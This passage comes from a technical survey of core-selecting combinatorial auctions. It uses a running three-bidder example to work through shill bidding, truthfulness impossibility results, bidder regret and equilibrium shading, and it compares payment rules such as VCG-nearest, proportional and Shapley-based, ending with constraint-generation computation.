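The proof takes only a few lines. Let *T* be any set of bidders, all of whom might be the same company. If that company had reported its combined values under one name in a VCG auction, it would have earned the value it adds to the whole group, $w(N) - w(N \setminus T)$. Shills are unprofitable relative to VCG if

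$$\sum_{i \in T} u_i \;\le\; w(N) - w(N \setminus T)$$

The allocation is efficient, so the utilities of the seller and all bidders add up to $w(N)$. The members of $T$ therefore earn at most $w(N) - w(N \setminus T)$ in total exactly when the seller and the other bidders together earn at least $w(N \setminus T)$, which is the core condition for $C = N \setminus T$. Letting $T$ range over all sets of bidders gives every core condition that involves the seller. Coalitions without the seller are worth 0, so they cannot block an individually rational outcome.

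The theorem compares shill bidding with honest bidding under VCG, so it does not show that a bidder in a core-selecting auction does best by bidding honestly under its own name. Shill bidding is also a concern outside anonymous online auctions. Day and Milgrom report that several of the largest companies in US spectrum auctions, including AT&T and T-Mobile, have at times had contracts with, or financial interests in, more than one bidder in the same auction.

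### Disqualifying a bidder

Under VCG, a seller can sometimes gain by excluding a bidder, as in Day and Milgrom's example with three bids of 10, where the two winners pay nothing. Sellers often can do this because they commonly finish checking bidders' finances and legal standing after the bids are in. In the core, the two winners must pay at least 10 in total, so the seller gains nothing by disqualifying one of them, because the two remaining bidders, with bids of 10 each, would bring in at most 10.

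Day and Milgrom also argued that minimum core revenue never falls when bids rise or new bidders enter, a property called revenue monotonicity. Laurent Lamy (2010) corrected this in a comment on their article, showing that the property holds with only two items, or under Ausubel and Milgrom's condition that a bidder adds no more value to a larger coalition than to a smaller one it contains. With three or more items and general preferences, it fails for every auction that selects bidder-optimal core payments, meaning that no bidder could pay less within the core unless another paid more.

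Suppose the winning bids in an auction of three items are 4 for A, 10 for B and 10 for C. One losing bidder offers 10 for A and B together, and another offers 10 for A and C together. For payments to be in the core, the winners of A and B must pay at least 10 between them, and so must the winners of A and C. The payment for A counts towards both totals, so revenue is lowest when the winner of A pays its full bid of 4. The other two winners then pay 6 each, and the seller receives 16.

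Suppose the winner of A raises its bid to 10. It pays 10, the other two pay nothing, and revenue falls to 10. If the seller disqualified this bidder, revenue would be 20. Day and Milgrom's proof correctly assumes that a higher bid raises the total value, but it doesn't account for how a higher total value also loosens the core conditions. Here the total value rises by 6, and the winners' combined utility, measured by their bids, rises by 12.

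### Whether a core outcome exists

With one seller, a core outcome always exists, because charging every winner its bid produces one. The seller then collects $w(N)$, the value of the efficient allocation, and no coalition can be worth more than that. In the running example, the winners pay 6 and 7, which is the corner of the triangle furthest from the VCG payments.

The core is therefore non-empty even when no competitive equilibrium exists. Milgrom (2007) notes in *Package Auctions and Exchanges* that this is typical when some goods are not substitutes. Suppose G still offers 10 for the pair, and its only rival would pay 6 for either item but has no use for a second. G should win both. To keep the rival from buying, each item must cost at least 6, but then the pair costs at least 12 and G will not buy it. No prices for the separate items give a competitive equilibrium, but any single payment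 from G between 6 and 10 is in the core.

The existence argument depends on having one seller without whom nobody can trade. In an exchange with several sellers, the core can be empty even if nobody has a spending limit. Suppose three sellers each own one of the items A, B and C, which are worth nothing to them, and three buyers each offer 10 for a different pair. Any two pairs overlap, so only one buyer can get a pair and the total value is 10.

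Each buyer and the two sellers it needs could create 10 by themselves, so each of these three groups must receive at least 10. The three groups' shares must therefore add up to at least 30, counting each seller twice and each buyer once. But all six participants have only 10 to share, so this sum can't exceed 20, and some group can do better by leaving however they divide the money.

Bichler and Waldherr propose using the least core in such cases, which is the set of outcomes that minimize the largest gain available to any departing group. In the three-seller example, that minimum is 10/3, or about 3.33. Reaching it requires the successful buyer to pay its full 10 and each seller to receive a third of it, including the seller whose item goes unsold.

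The link between substitutes and the core is also weaker in exchanges, where bidders may buy or sell. Rostek and Yoder (2015), in *Core Selection in Auctions and Exchanges*, study exchanges for perfectly divisible goods. The VCG outcome there can lie outside the core even if all bidders regard the goods as substitutes, and even if there is only one good.

### Reported values and true values

The auctioneer sees only bids, so a core-selecting rule guarantees payments in the core of the reported values. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) calls this the revealed core and notes that defining it does not require knowing anyone's true costs. If bidders misreport, the outcome may be outside the core of the true values.

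Suppose L1 bids 4 for A and L2 bids 5 for B, while G bids its true value of 10 for the pair. The auctioneer gives the pair to G, which pays between 9 and 10. Based on the bids, no group can do better, but L1 and L2 actually value the items at 13 in total and could offer the seller 5.5 each, leaving both of them and the seller better off. This is a realistic concern because core-selecting rules generally cannot be truthful when the VCG payments lie outside the core.

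If bidders know one another's values, they can misreport and still reach an outcome in the true core. Day and Milgrom show that for every bidder-optimal core outcome, some set of bids produces it and is an equilibrium in every core-selecting auction. Each bidder lowers all its bids by the utility it would get in that outcome. To reach payments of 5 and 5, L1 bids 5 instead of 6 and L2 bids 5 instead of 7. Together their bids match G's 10, and if the auctioneer breaks the tie in their favour, any core-selecting rule must charge them 5 each. Neither can bid less without losing. Ausubel and Milgrom (2002), in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, likewise find that equilibria of their auction, in which proxies place rising bids for the bidders over several rounds, lie in the true core.

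Bidders who know only their own values cannot coordinate so precisely. *On the Impossibility of Core-Selecting Auctions* (Goeree and Lien, 2016) works out the equilibrium in a simple auction of this kind under a core-selecting rule. The rule had lower expected revenue and efficiency than VCG, and its outcomes were on average further from the true core. Prasad and colleagues note that Ausubel and Baranov reached the opposite result, so the comparison depends on the setting.

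They still consider the revealed core useful to a regulator. If a losing group's bids could not have beaten the winners' payments, the group has no meaningful ground for complaint, whatever its members privately thought the items were worth.

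## Can core payments be truthful?

In the running example, no payment rule can be both truthful and core-selecting. Suppose a rule were both, and L1 valued A at only 3.1 while L2 still bid 7 and G still bid 10. Core payments require the efficient allocation, so L1 would still win, because 3.1 + 7 is more than 10. Individual rationality would limit its payment to 3.1. If L1 instead valued A at 6, it could still bid 3.1, so a truthful rule could not charge it more than 3.1 then either. The same argument holds with any value above 3 in place of 3.1, so L1 pays at most 3. Likewise, L2 pays at most 4. The seller therefore receives at most 7, and G would pay more than that, so the payments are not in the core.

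### The impossibility result

The general proof replaces the bidder with value 3.1 by one that values nothing. As Green and Laffont proved, if the set of possible values is rich enough, a truthful and efficient rule must charge bidder *i* some amount $h_i(v_{-i})$ minus the value the others receive. A bidder that values nothing leaves the others with their best total, $w(v_{-i})$, so it pays $h_i(v_{-i}) - w(v_{-i})$. Individual rationality requires this to be zero or less. Since $h_i$ does not depend on bidder *i*'s own values, the limit $h_i(v_{-i}) \le w(v_{-i})$ applies whatever those values are, and therefore

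$$p_i \;\le\; w(v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(S_j^*) \;=\; p_i^{VCG}$$

But core payments are never below the VCG payments. A truthful core-selecting rule must therefore charge exactly the VCG payments, and if these lie outside the core, no such rule exists. Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Envy Quotes and the Iterated Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auction*, state this result and credit it to an early version of Goeree and Lien's paper.

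In the published paper, Goeree and Lien allow any auction format and no longer require that honesty be best whatever the others bid. They assume that each bidder knows its own values and the distribution of everyone else's. Even then, the equilibrium outcome cannot always lie in the core of the true values unless it is the same as under VCG.

The proof combines two facts. First, a bidder's utility in the core never exceeds its VCG utility. Second, when values are independent, every efficient auction gives a bidder the same expected utility as VCG, up to a constant, for the reason behind the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. The constant is zero here because a bidder that values nothing gains nothing in the core. Since the core utility never exceeds the VCG utility and has the same average, the two must be equal, except in cases with probability zero.

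Even when the VCG payments are in the core, the result rules out other core payments. Suppose two bidders have nearly identical values for up to four identical items: 10 for one, 18 for two, 24 for three and 28 for four. Each should get two. Under VCG, each pays about 28 − 18 = 10, or 5 per item. In a competitive equilibrium, the price per item must be at least about 6, because at any lower price both bidders would want a third item. Both outcomes are in the core, but Goeree and Lien show that no auction can reliably produce the competitive outcome in equilibrium.

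### When the VCG payments are in the core

A truthful core rule therefore exists only where VCG already is one. The condition from the previous section, that a bidder adds no more value to a coalition than to any smaller coalition within it, is called submodularity. In symbols, for any two sets of bidders *C* and *D*,

$$w(C) + w(D) \;\ge\; w(C \cup D) + w(C \cap D)$$

If *C* is G and L1, and *D* is G and L2, the left side is 10 + 10 = 20 and the right side is 13 + 10 = 23. The condition fails by 3, the same amount by which the VCG revenue of 7 falls short of the core. If G instead valued each item at 5 separately, the left side would be 11 + 12 = 23 and the condition would hold.

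Goel and colleagues describe another favourable case, in which each bidder has a single value for winning and the sets of bidders that can win together form a matroid. In a matroid, when one winner leaves, at most one loser takes its place and the other winners stay. For example, if two identical items are sold to bidders who want one each, and the bids are 9, 8 and 4, both winners pay 4, which is also the lowest core price. The running example is different because removing L1 also displaces L2.

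Whether the condition holds can depend on market details that have little to do with the items themselves. *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks* (Csáji and Csercsik, 2026) studies auctions of gas pipeline capacity. A buyer needs capacity along a whole route from a source to its location, so the pipes on that route look like complements. But if every source is open to all buyers at the same price, and buyers do not care where their gas comes from, the auctioneer can reroute gas freely. Opposite flows through a pipe then cancel out, and the problem becomes sending a single commodity through the network. The paper proves that coalition values are submodular in this case, so the VCG payments are in the core.

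This fails when some buyers have private access to a source. In their example, one pipe runs from node 1 to node 2 and another from node 2 to node 3, each with room for one unit. One buyer wants gas sent from 1 to 3, another from 1 to 2, and a third from 2 to 3, through an entry point at node 2 that only the third buyer may use. Each would pay up to 2. Under VCG, the buyers of the two short routes win and pay nothing, although the buyer of the long route would pay 2 for both pipes. If anyone could draw gas at node 2, the long-route buyer would need only the second pipe, and the conflict between VCG and the core would disappear.

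### How much a bidder can gain by misreporting

When the VCG payments are outside the core, a core rule gives some bidder a reason to misreport. Day and Milgrom show that, with the other bids fixed, the most a winner can gain by misreporting, called its regret, is its payment under honest bidding minus its VCG payment.

Under a core rule, bidder *i* cannot get more than its VCG utility, $w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\})$, whatever it reports. Here $w$ uses *i*'s true values and the others' bids. No allocation is worth more than $w(N)$, so if *i* got more than its VCG utility, the seller and the other bidders would share less than $w(N \setminus \{i\})$. They could create that much value without *i*, so they would block the outcome, and the rule could not choose it.

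Bidder *i* can also reach this limit. In the version of the proof by Prasad and colleagues, it bids only on the bundle it would win honestly, and bids its VCG payment for it. It then ties with the best allocation that excludes it. If the auctioneer breaks the tie in its favour, it wins and pays no more than its bid. Its regret is therefore

$$\left(v_i(S_i^*) - p_i^{VCG}\right) - \left(v_i(S_i^*) - p_i\right) = p_i - p_i^{VCG}$$

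L1 could bid just above 3, or L2 just above 4, and still win if the other bid honestly. If both lowered their bids this way, G would win, because its bid of 10 would exceed their combined bids of about 7. Regret measures how much one bidder could gain by changing only its own bid, if it knew the other bids.

The regrets sum to the seller's revenue minus the VCG revenue. In the running example, the core requires revenue of at least 10 and VCG collects 7, so the regrets sum to at least 3 under any core rule. If both winners pay their bids, the sum is 13 − 7 = 6. The sum is 3 at every minimum-revenue point, but the split between the winners varies. At (3, 7) L2 has all the regret, while at (4.5, 5.5) each winner has a regret of 1.5.

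This is the main argument for minimum-revenue payments, since no other core payments have a smaller total regret. Day and Milgrom use a weaker standard, under which a core rule is acceptable if no other core rule would lower one bidder's regret without raising another's. Every bidder-optimal rule meets this standard, but some have much higher total regret than others. In the three-item auction from the previous section, where the winning bids are 4, 10 and 10, the VCG payments are 0, 6 and 6. The payments (4, 6, 6) and (0, 10, 10) are both bidder-optimal, but their total regrets are 4 and 8, respectively.

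Regret also doesn't measure how much a bidder gains from a small misreport. Suppose L1 and L2 split the missing 3 equally, so that L1 pays 4.5. If L1 lowers its bid from 6 to 5, L2's VCG payment rises from 4 to 5. Only 2 is then missing, so L1 pays 4. L1 saves half a unit for each unit it takes off its bid.

No core rule can always prevent a winner's payment from rising with its own bid. Abhishek and Hajek (2012), in *On the Incentive to Deviate in Core Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, show that for any core rule and any number of winners *w* of at least two, there is an auction in which some winner's payment rises at least 1 − 1/*w* times as fast as its bid. This minimum is one half with two winners and 0.9 with ten, compared with a rate of 1 when winners pay their bids. They conjecture that the rate never exceeds 1 under one common rule, which picks the core payments closest to VCG, but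 they prove this only for a special pattern of competition.

### What bidders do in equilibrium

Bidders rarely know one another's bids, so the practical question is how far they would shade their own and how much harm that would do. Researchers have answered it mainly for auctions with the same structure as the running example. Goeree and Lien draw all three values independently and uniformly, which on the example's scale means between 0 and 10 for each local bidder and between 0 and 20 for the global bidder. The payment rule picks the minimum-revenue core point nearest to the VCG payments.

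G has no reason to shade, because if it wins it pays the sum of the local bids, whatever it bid itself. L1 weighs two effects when it considers raising its bid *b* by a small amount ε:

- With probability ε/20 the increase turns a loss into a win. L1 then pays its own bid and gains $v - b$.
- If L1 would have won anyway and G's bid is higher than L1's, the increase adds ε/2 to L1's payment. The probability of this is L2's average bid divided by 20.

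The effects balance when L1 shades its bid by half of L2's average bid. L2 reasons the same way, so both subtract the same amount, 30 − 20√2, or about 1.72. A local bidder whose value is below that bids zero.

With the values of the running example, L1 would bid 4.28 and L2 would bid 5.28. Their total of 9.57 is less than 10, so G wins, and the auction creates a value of 10 instead of 13. The seller receives 9.57, compared with 7 under VCG. But if G's value were 15, G would win under either rule, and shading would cut its payment from 13 to 9.57. Goeree and Lien find that, on average, the core rule produces 98% of the value and 91% of the revenue of VCG, and its outcomes are 26% further from the true core than VCG's.

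Ausubel and Baranov (2010), in *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information*, find the same equilibrium but question the assumption that bidders' values are independent. Two local bidders in a spectrum auction might plan to use the same technology in different regions, so if one licence is valuable, the other probably is too. In their model, the local bidders' values are identical with probability γ and independent otherwise, and neither bidder knows which is the case.

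They also compare several core rules. One imitates an auction in which proxies raise the bids step by step. It splits G's bid equally between L1 and L2. If half of G's bid is more than one of them bid, that bidder pays its own bid and the other pays the rest. The table gives their results on the scale of the running example. The percentages are the shares of auctions that end in the efficient allocation, a stricter measure than the share of value that Goeree and Lien report.

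| Payment rule | Revenue, γ = 0 | Revenue, γ = 0.5 | Revenue, γ = 1 | Efficient, γ = 0 | Efficient, γ = 0.5 | Efficient, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 5.83 | 5.42 | 5.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Core point nearest VCG | 5.33 | 5.20 | 5.19 | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Proxy rule | 5.36 | 5.85 | 6.67 | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Winners pay their bids | 5.47 | 5.41 | 5.41 | 88% | 90% | 90% |

VCG revenue falls as correlation rises, because both local bidders have high values more often, and that is when VCG revenue is lowest. The proxy rule improves because L1's own bid affects its payment only if it is less than half of G's. If L1 and L2 always have the same value and bid honestly, they win only when each bids at least half of G's bid, so each pays half of G's bid. L1 could sometimes pay less by shading. With both values at 6 and G's bid at 10, L1 could bid 4.5 and win A for 4.5 instead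 of 5. But if G bid 11, L1 would lose with that bid, when an honest bid would have won A for 5.5. Because G's value is uniform, the expected saving equals the expected loss, so L1 gains nothing on average by shading. Honest bidding is therefore an equilibrium, and its revenue is a third higher than under VCG. In another equilibrium, one local bidder bids honestly and the other bids zero.

The more favourable result therefore depends on the payment rule as well as on correlation. The rule that stays nearest to VCG earns less than VCG at γ = 0.5 and only slightly more at γ = 1. When Ausubel and Baranov draw the local bidders' values from a distribution weighted towards high values, both core rules earn more than VCG at every level of correlation, including none. When more local bidders must jointly outbid G, they shade their bids more, and the core rules do less well relative to VCG.

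The last row of the table shows why core rules shouldn't be judged by regret alone. Charging winners their bids gives the largest regret of any core rule, yet with independent values it earns more revenue and reaches the efficient allocation more often than either minimum-revenue rule. Regret measures how much one bidder could gain by misreporting if everyone else bid truthfully, but bidders in equilibrium don't assume that others are truthful. The revenue and efficiency figures for this rule rely on a numerical method from Baranov (2011), in *Essays on Package Auctions*, because its equilibrium has no known exact formula.

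Repeating the auction may undo some of the shading. Othman and Sandholm propose running a core-selecting auction in rounds and quoting each loser a current price for the bundles it wants. If L1 and L2 have bid 4.28 and 5.28, L1 would be quoted about 4.28 for A, which is less than the 6 it is worth to L1, and L2 would get a similar quote for B. Once they raise their bids enough, they beat G. Othman and Sandholm prove that if bidders keep responding to such quotes, the auction almost surely settles at an outcome that is in the true core up to small errors set by the bid increment. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the proof assumes that bidders respond to the quotes, and the auction gives them no strict incentive to do so. For example, L1 might prefer to wait for L2 to raise its bid.

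### When the auctioneer knows something about the values

The impossibility proof needs the possibility of a bidder that values nothing. If the auctioneer can rule that bidder out, it can charge more than VCG without losing truthfulness. Prasad and colleagues base a payment rule on this idea. Instead of comparing the auction with one in which bidder *i* is absent, they compare it with one in which *i* has the weakest values it could possibly have:

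$$p_i^{WT} = \min_{\tilde v_i \in \Theta_i} w(\tilde v_i, v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(S_j^*)$$

Here $\Theta_i$ is the set of values the auctioneer considers possible for bidder *i*, given the other bids. If the auctioneer rules out no values, the weakest type has zero value for every bundle, and the formula gives the VCG payment. If the auctioneer knows *i*'s values exactly, *i* pays its full value.

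Suppose the auctioneer knows that L1 and L2 each value their item at 5 or more. At L1's lowest possible value, the best total would be 5 + 7 = 12, so L1 pays 12 − 7 = 5. At L2's lowest possible value, the best total would be 6 + 5 = 11, so L2 pays 11 − 6 = 5. The payments (5, 5) add up to G's 10 and are in the core. They are truthful because neither bidder's payment depends on its own report. They are also individually rational if the auctioneer is right that neither bidder's value is below 5.

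The weakest-type payments are the highest that any efficient, truthful and individually rational auction can charge, as long as the set of possible values is closed and convex. They therefore replace the VCG payments in the impossibility result. No truthful core rule exists if they lie outside the core, but there can be infinitely many if they lie inside it and can be lowered without leaving it. For example, with a lower limit of 5.5, L1 and L2 would pay 5.5 each, and the auctioneer could lower the total by up to 1 and stay in the core.

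The information has to be strong relative to the competition. With a lower limit of 4, the weakest-type payments are 4 and 4, and their total is 2 short of the core. Even the limit of 5 fails if G bids 12, because L1 and L2 still win but pay 5 and 6, which total less than 12. To guarantee core payments, the weakest-type payments must be in the core for every combination of values the auctioneer considers possible.

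Weaker information still reduces regret. Prasad and colleagues propose using the cheapest core payments that are no lower than the weakest-type payments. A winner's regret is then its payment minus its weakest-type payment, because it can no longer pose as a bidder with an impossibly low value. With the lower limit of 4, total regret in the running example falls from 3 to 2.

In one of their examples, three bidders each bid 20 for one item and win against bids on pairs and on all three items. The VCG payments are 10 each and the minimum core revenue is 41, which leaves a total regret of 11. If the auctioneer knows that the second winner's value is at least 17 and the third's at least 15, the weakest-type payments are 10, 17 and 15. The lowest core payments at least as high as these are 11, 17 and 15. Revenue rises to 43 and total regret falls to 1.

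### Keeping truthfulness and giving up efficiency

An auctioneer that knows nothing about the bidders' values can still keep the auction truthful if it sometimes accepts an inefficient allocation. In the running example, suppose G wins if its bid is more than twice the lower of the two local bids, and pays twice that lower bid. Otherwise L1 and L2 win and each pays half of G's bid. No bidder's price depends on its own bid, so the rule is truthful. With bids of 6, 7 and 10, the local bidders win and pay 5 each, which is in the core. But if L1 bid 2 and L2 bid 9, G would win and pay only 4, even though the local bids total 11, more than G's 10, and any core outcome would raise at least 10.

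Goel and colleagues look for truthful auctions that limit this kind of loss in the worst case. They call a truthful auction α-core-competitive if its revenue is always at least 1/α of the minimum core revenue. VCG is not α-core-competitive for any α, because its revenue can be zero when the minimum core revenue is positive.

Their application is a web page with space for either one image advertisement or *k* text advertisements, so the image advertiser corresponds to G. They require truthfulness because these auctions run so often and so fast that advertisers have no time to work out an equilibrium for each one. They construct a randomized auction with α of order ln ln *k* and a deterministic one with α of order √(ln *k*), and prove that no auction of either kind can do better by more than a constant factor. Both quantities grow very slowly with *k*. For a thousand text advertisements, they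 are about 1.9 and 2.6, before constant factors.

Randomization suits advertising, where a seller cares about the average over many small sales, but a government selling spectrum once may not accept a lottery. Prasad and colleagues object to the whole approach because it sacrifices efficiency, which is one of the main reasons for wanting core payments.

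## Which payment rules select a core point, and how are they computed?

An auctioneer who gives up truthfulness for core payments still has to decide which core payments to charge. In the running example, the minimum-revenue core alone runs from (3, 7) to (6, 4), so L1 might pay anything from 3 to 6. *A New Payment Rule for Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (Erdil and Klemperer, 2009) mentions experiments modelled on real sales in which total core payments were about ten times the VCG payments. In such a sale, the choice between two minimum-revenue rules could change who pays as much as 90% of the total.

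### The main rules

The simplest core rule is pay-as-bid, which charges L1 6 and L2 7. Its total of 13 is 3 more than the core requires.

The proportional rule charges every winner the same fraction of its bid, using the smallest fraction that gives core payments. In the example that fraction is 10/13, so L1 pays about 4.62 and L2 about 5.38. The proxy rule charges every winner the same amount, or its full bid if that is lower. The smallest amount that gives core payments here is 5.

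Other rules fix a reference point $r$ and charge the payments in the minimum-revenue core that lie closest to it:

$$\min_{p} \sum_i (p_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to } p \text{ being in the minimum-revenue core}$$

VCG-nearest, also called the quadratic rule, uses the VCG payments as its reference point. These are 3 and 4, which total 3 less than G's bid. The nearest core point splits that shortfall equally, so the winners pay 4.5 and 5.5. Zero-nearest starts from (0, 0) and splits all 10 equally, so each winner pays 5. If an equal split would take a winner above its bid, that winner pays its bid and the other pays the rest. For example, if G bid 12.5, L1 would pay 6 and L2 would pay 6.5 under zero-nearest.

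In *Shapley-Based Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, Bosshard and Seuken (2021) take their reference point from the Shapley value, a standard way to divide the value a group creates. Each bidder receives the average value it adds on arrival when the bidders arrive in random order. L1 adds 6 if it arrives before G, nothing if it arrives between G and L2, and 3 if it arrives last. These cases have probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, so L1 adds 4 on average. Its reference payment is its bid minus this average, 6 − 4 = 2. The same calculation gives 2.5 for L2. Together, the two payments are 5.5 short of G's bid, and adding half the shortfall to each gives 4.75 and 5.25.

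The leximin rule, from *Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, maximizes the smallest utility among the winners, then the next smallest, and so on. In the running example, each winner gains 1.5, so the payments are the same as under VCG-nearest.

The leximin and VCG-nearest rules can differ when one winner shares rivals with several others. Suppose three winners bid 2 each for A, B and C, one loser bids 2 for A and B together, and another bids 2 for B and C together. The minimum-revenue core payments charge the winner of B its full bid of 2 and the others nothing. The leximin rule charges each winner 1, which raises the total from 2 to 3. With ten winners, the paper's bound guarantees only that the leximin rule leaves them at least a third of the total utility they would have in the minimum-revenue core.

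| Rule | L1 and L2 pay | Truthful | Individually rational | No deficit | In the core | Always minimum-revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 3, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | Not applicable |
| Pay-as-bid | 6, 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportional | 4.62, 5.38 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proxy | 5, 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| VCG-nearest | 4.5, 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
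| Zero-nearest | 5, 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley-nearest | 4.75, 5.25 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | 4.5, 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The table assumes a single seller that places no value on the items, and "in the core" means in the core defined by the reported values. All the core rules get the same marks on the four main demands, so an auctioneer has to use other criteria to choose among them.

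### Smallest total or smallest individual regret

Core payment rules can be compared by regret, which is a winner's payment minus its VCG payment. Minimum-revenue rules give the smallest total regret, but another rule may give a lower maximum regret for any single winner. Day and Raghavan (2005), in *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*, give an example with three items. Three bidders win A, B and C with bids of 20 each. One loser offers 28 for A and B, another offers 26 for A and C, and three more offer 10 for one item each. Each winner's VCG payment is 10.

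VCG-nearest charges 16, 12 and 10, for a total of 38. Total regret is 8, and the winner of A bears 6 of it. An auctioneer could instead minimize the largest individual regret, as the Threshold rule does in exchanges. The payments would then be 14, 14 and 12. No winner's regret would exceed 4, but total regret would rise to 10.

Day and Raghavan prefer the smaller total because the winners could reach it anyway by colluding. If the auctioneer planned to charge 14, 14 and 12, the winners could agree to bid 16, 12 and 10, and the winners of B and C could each secretly pay the winner of A 1. The winner of A would still pay 14 overall, and the other two would each save 1. After the secret payments, the winners of A and B would together pay only 27 for items that a loser would have bought for 28. A rule that charges the smallest total removes the reason for this kind of deal.

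### Lowering a bid a little

Under VCG-nearest, L1 can lower its bid by *d* and save *d*/2. If the local bidders bid $b_1$ and $b_2$, both less than G's bid $g$, and win, then L1 pays

$$p_1 = \frac{b_1 + (g - b_2)}{2}$$

This is halfway between L1's bid and its VCG payment, and the VCG payment stays the same when L1 changes its bid. The saving continues until *d* reaches 3, when L1 both bids and pays 3.

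Erdil and Klemperer think these small reductions matter more than regret. To gain the full 1.5, L1 must bid barely above 3, and it then loses A if L2 bids slightly less than expected or G bids slightly more. Reducing its bid by 0.1 is much safer. L1 saves 0.05 whenever it still wins, and it loses A only if it would otherwise have won by less than 0.1, when winning would have earned it almost nothing. Bidders in a complicated auction are also more likely to notice a small saving like this than to work out their best misreport.

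They therefore propose reference rules, which pick the minimum-revenue core point nearest to reference payments that may depend on the losers' bids but not on the winners'. For example, setting each local bidder's reference payment to half of G's bid gives payments of 5 and 5. L1 then saves nothing by lowering its bid from 6 to 5, and L2 saves nothing by lowering its bid from 7 to 5.

The protection fails for a winner that bids below its reference payment. If L1 valued A at only 4, it would pay its full bid, so it would save one unit for each unit it cut from that bid. L2 would then pay 6, and a small cut to its own bid would save it nothing. The two savings rates still sum to 1, the same as under VCG-nearest, where each is one half. Erdil and Klemperer prove that in auctions of two items, where each bidder wants A, B or the pair, some reference rule always keeps this sum at or below its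 level under VCG-nearest. Large misreports remain as profitable as before, since L1 could still bid just above 3 and pay about that.

The Shapley-based rule lies between the two. In the running example, L1 saves a quarter of any small reduction in its bid. But if it bid 4, it would pay its full bid, as under the reference rule, and would save the full amount of any further reduction.

This doesn't establish which rule works best once bidders adjust to it. Erdil and Klemperer find that VCG-nearest is the most efficient minimum-revenue rule in one very simple equilibrium model, where values are uniformly distributed and everyone knows the losing bids in advance. They give this result little weight because bidders rarely know the losing bids. A computer search reported in *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* found core rules that beat VCG-nearest on efficiency, incentives and revenue.

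### When a higher bid lowers the payment

Under VCG-nearest, a bidder can sometimes pay less by bidding more. Bosshard, Wang and Seuken (2018) show this with two items in *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, and the same manipulation works in the running example. Suppose L2 keeps its bid of 7 for B and adds a bid of 12 for the pair, although A is worth nothing to it. L1 and L2 still win one item each, because 6 + 7 is more than 12. But without L1 the auctioneer could sell the pair to L2 for 12, so L1's VCG payment rises from 3 to 12 − 7 = 5. L2's VCG payment stays at 4. The two payments now total 9, which is 1 short of G's bid of 10. Splitting that shortfall equally, L1 pays 5.5 and L2 pays 4.5, which is 1 less than L2 paid before.

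This is risky for L2. If L1 had bid less than 5, L2 would have won the pair and paid 10 for it, although the pair is worth only 7 to L2. Bosshard and colleagues are also concerned about how such bids interact with the rules of real spectrum auctions. Many of these auctions have several rounds of rising prices before the final bids, and activity rules require final bids to be consistent with earlier demand. A bidder might exaggerate its demand to satisfy those rules while keeping its payment low.

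The anomaly can occur even if each bidder bids on only one bundle. Bosshard and colleagues construct an auction with 11 bidders and six items in which one winner raises its bid from 4 to 5 and its payment falls from about 3.08 to 3. The higher bid lowers another winner's VCG payment from 2 to 1, which moves the reference point. In this auction the minimum-revenue core is a line segment along which the two winners' payments rise and fall together, so both payments fall.

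Fritsch and colleagues studied auctions in which each bidder bids on a single bundle. They showed that a winner's VCG-nearest payment never falls as its bid rises if one core condition, combined with individual rationality, implies all the others. In the running example, the condition that L1 and L2 together pay at least 10 implies the rest. More generally, one condition is enough whenever the bidders fall into groups such that bundles overlap between any two groups but never within one. L1 and L2 form one such group and G forms another.

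They also prove that the anomaly cannot occur if at most three bidders can win together, even when several core conditions matter. The auction with 11 bidders has six winners. If payments never fall as bids rise, a bidder with one bundle cannot gain by bidding more than its value.

The proportional and proxy rules avoid the anomaly in every auction where each bidder bids on one bundle. Bosshard and colleagues first believed this also held for bidders with several bundles, but later corrected the claim. In a counterexample from Fritsch and colleagues, one bidder offers 12 for A or 18 for A and B together, and another offers 9 for B. The first wins A and the second wins B. The second bidder must pay at least 18 − 12 = 6, which is two thirds of its bid, so the proportional rule also charges the first bidder two thirds of its bid, or 8. If the first bidder raises its bid for A to 15, the second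 must pay only 3, or one third of its bid, and the first bidder's payment falls to 5.

The same example shows a drawback of the proportional rule. The VCG payments for the original bids, 0 and 6, are already in the core, so VCG-nearest would charge those amounts. The proportional rule charges the first bidder 8, even though no rival's bid makes it necessary for that bidder to pay anything.

### Constraint generation

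Computing any of these payments looks difficult because the core has a condition for every set of bidders, which means more than a billion conditions for 30 bidders. The right-hand side of each one is itself the answer to a winner determination problem. But very few of the conditions affect the payments. Day and Raghavan's algorithm finds the ones that matter through constraint generation, a method from the 1950s for optimization problems with too many conditions to write down. Day and Cramton (2012), in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, adapted it to rules such as VCG-nearest. The adapted version has five steps:

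1. Solve winner determination with all the bids, then once without each winner, to find the winners and their VCG payments. Use the VCG payments as the first proposal.
2. Lower each winner's bids by the utility it would get under the proposal, leave the losers' bids alone, and solve winner determination again.
3. If the new best total is no higher than the proposed revenue, stop. Otherwise, the bidders who win in step 2 form a blocking coalition, so add its core condition to a list.
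4. Find the smallest total revenue that satisfies every condition on the list, with no payment above a winner's bid or below its VCG payment. Then find the payments with that total that are closest to the reference point.
5. Return to step 2 with these payments as the new proposal.

The algorithm lowers the winners' bids in step 2 because a current winner would join a rival coalition only if it kept at least the utility it already has. Under the VCG payments L2 gains 3, so a coalition that gave it B could count on only 7 − 3 = 4 from it. Losers have no utility to protect and can offer their full bids. If $p$ is the proposal, $W$ the set of winners and $C$ the set of bidders who receive something in an alternative allocation $S$, the most that any coalition could offer the seller is

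$$z(p) = \max_{S} \left[ \sum_{j \in C} v_j(S_j) - \sum_{i \in W \cap C} \left( v_i(S_i^*) - p_i \right) \right]$$

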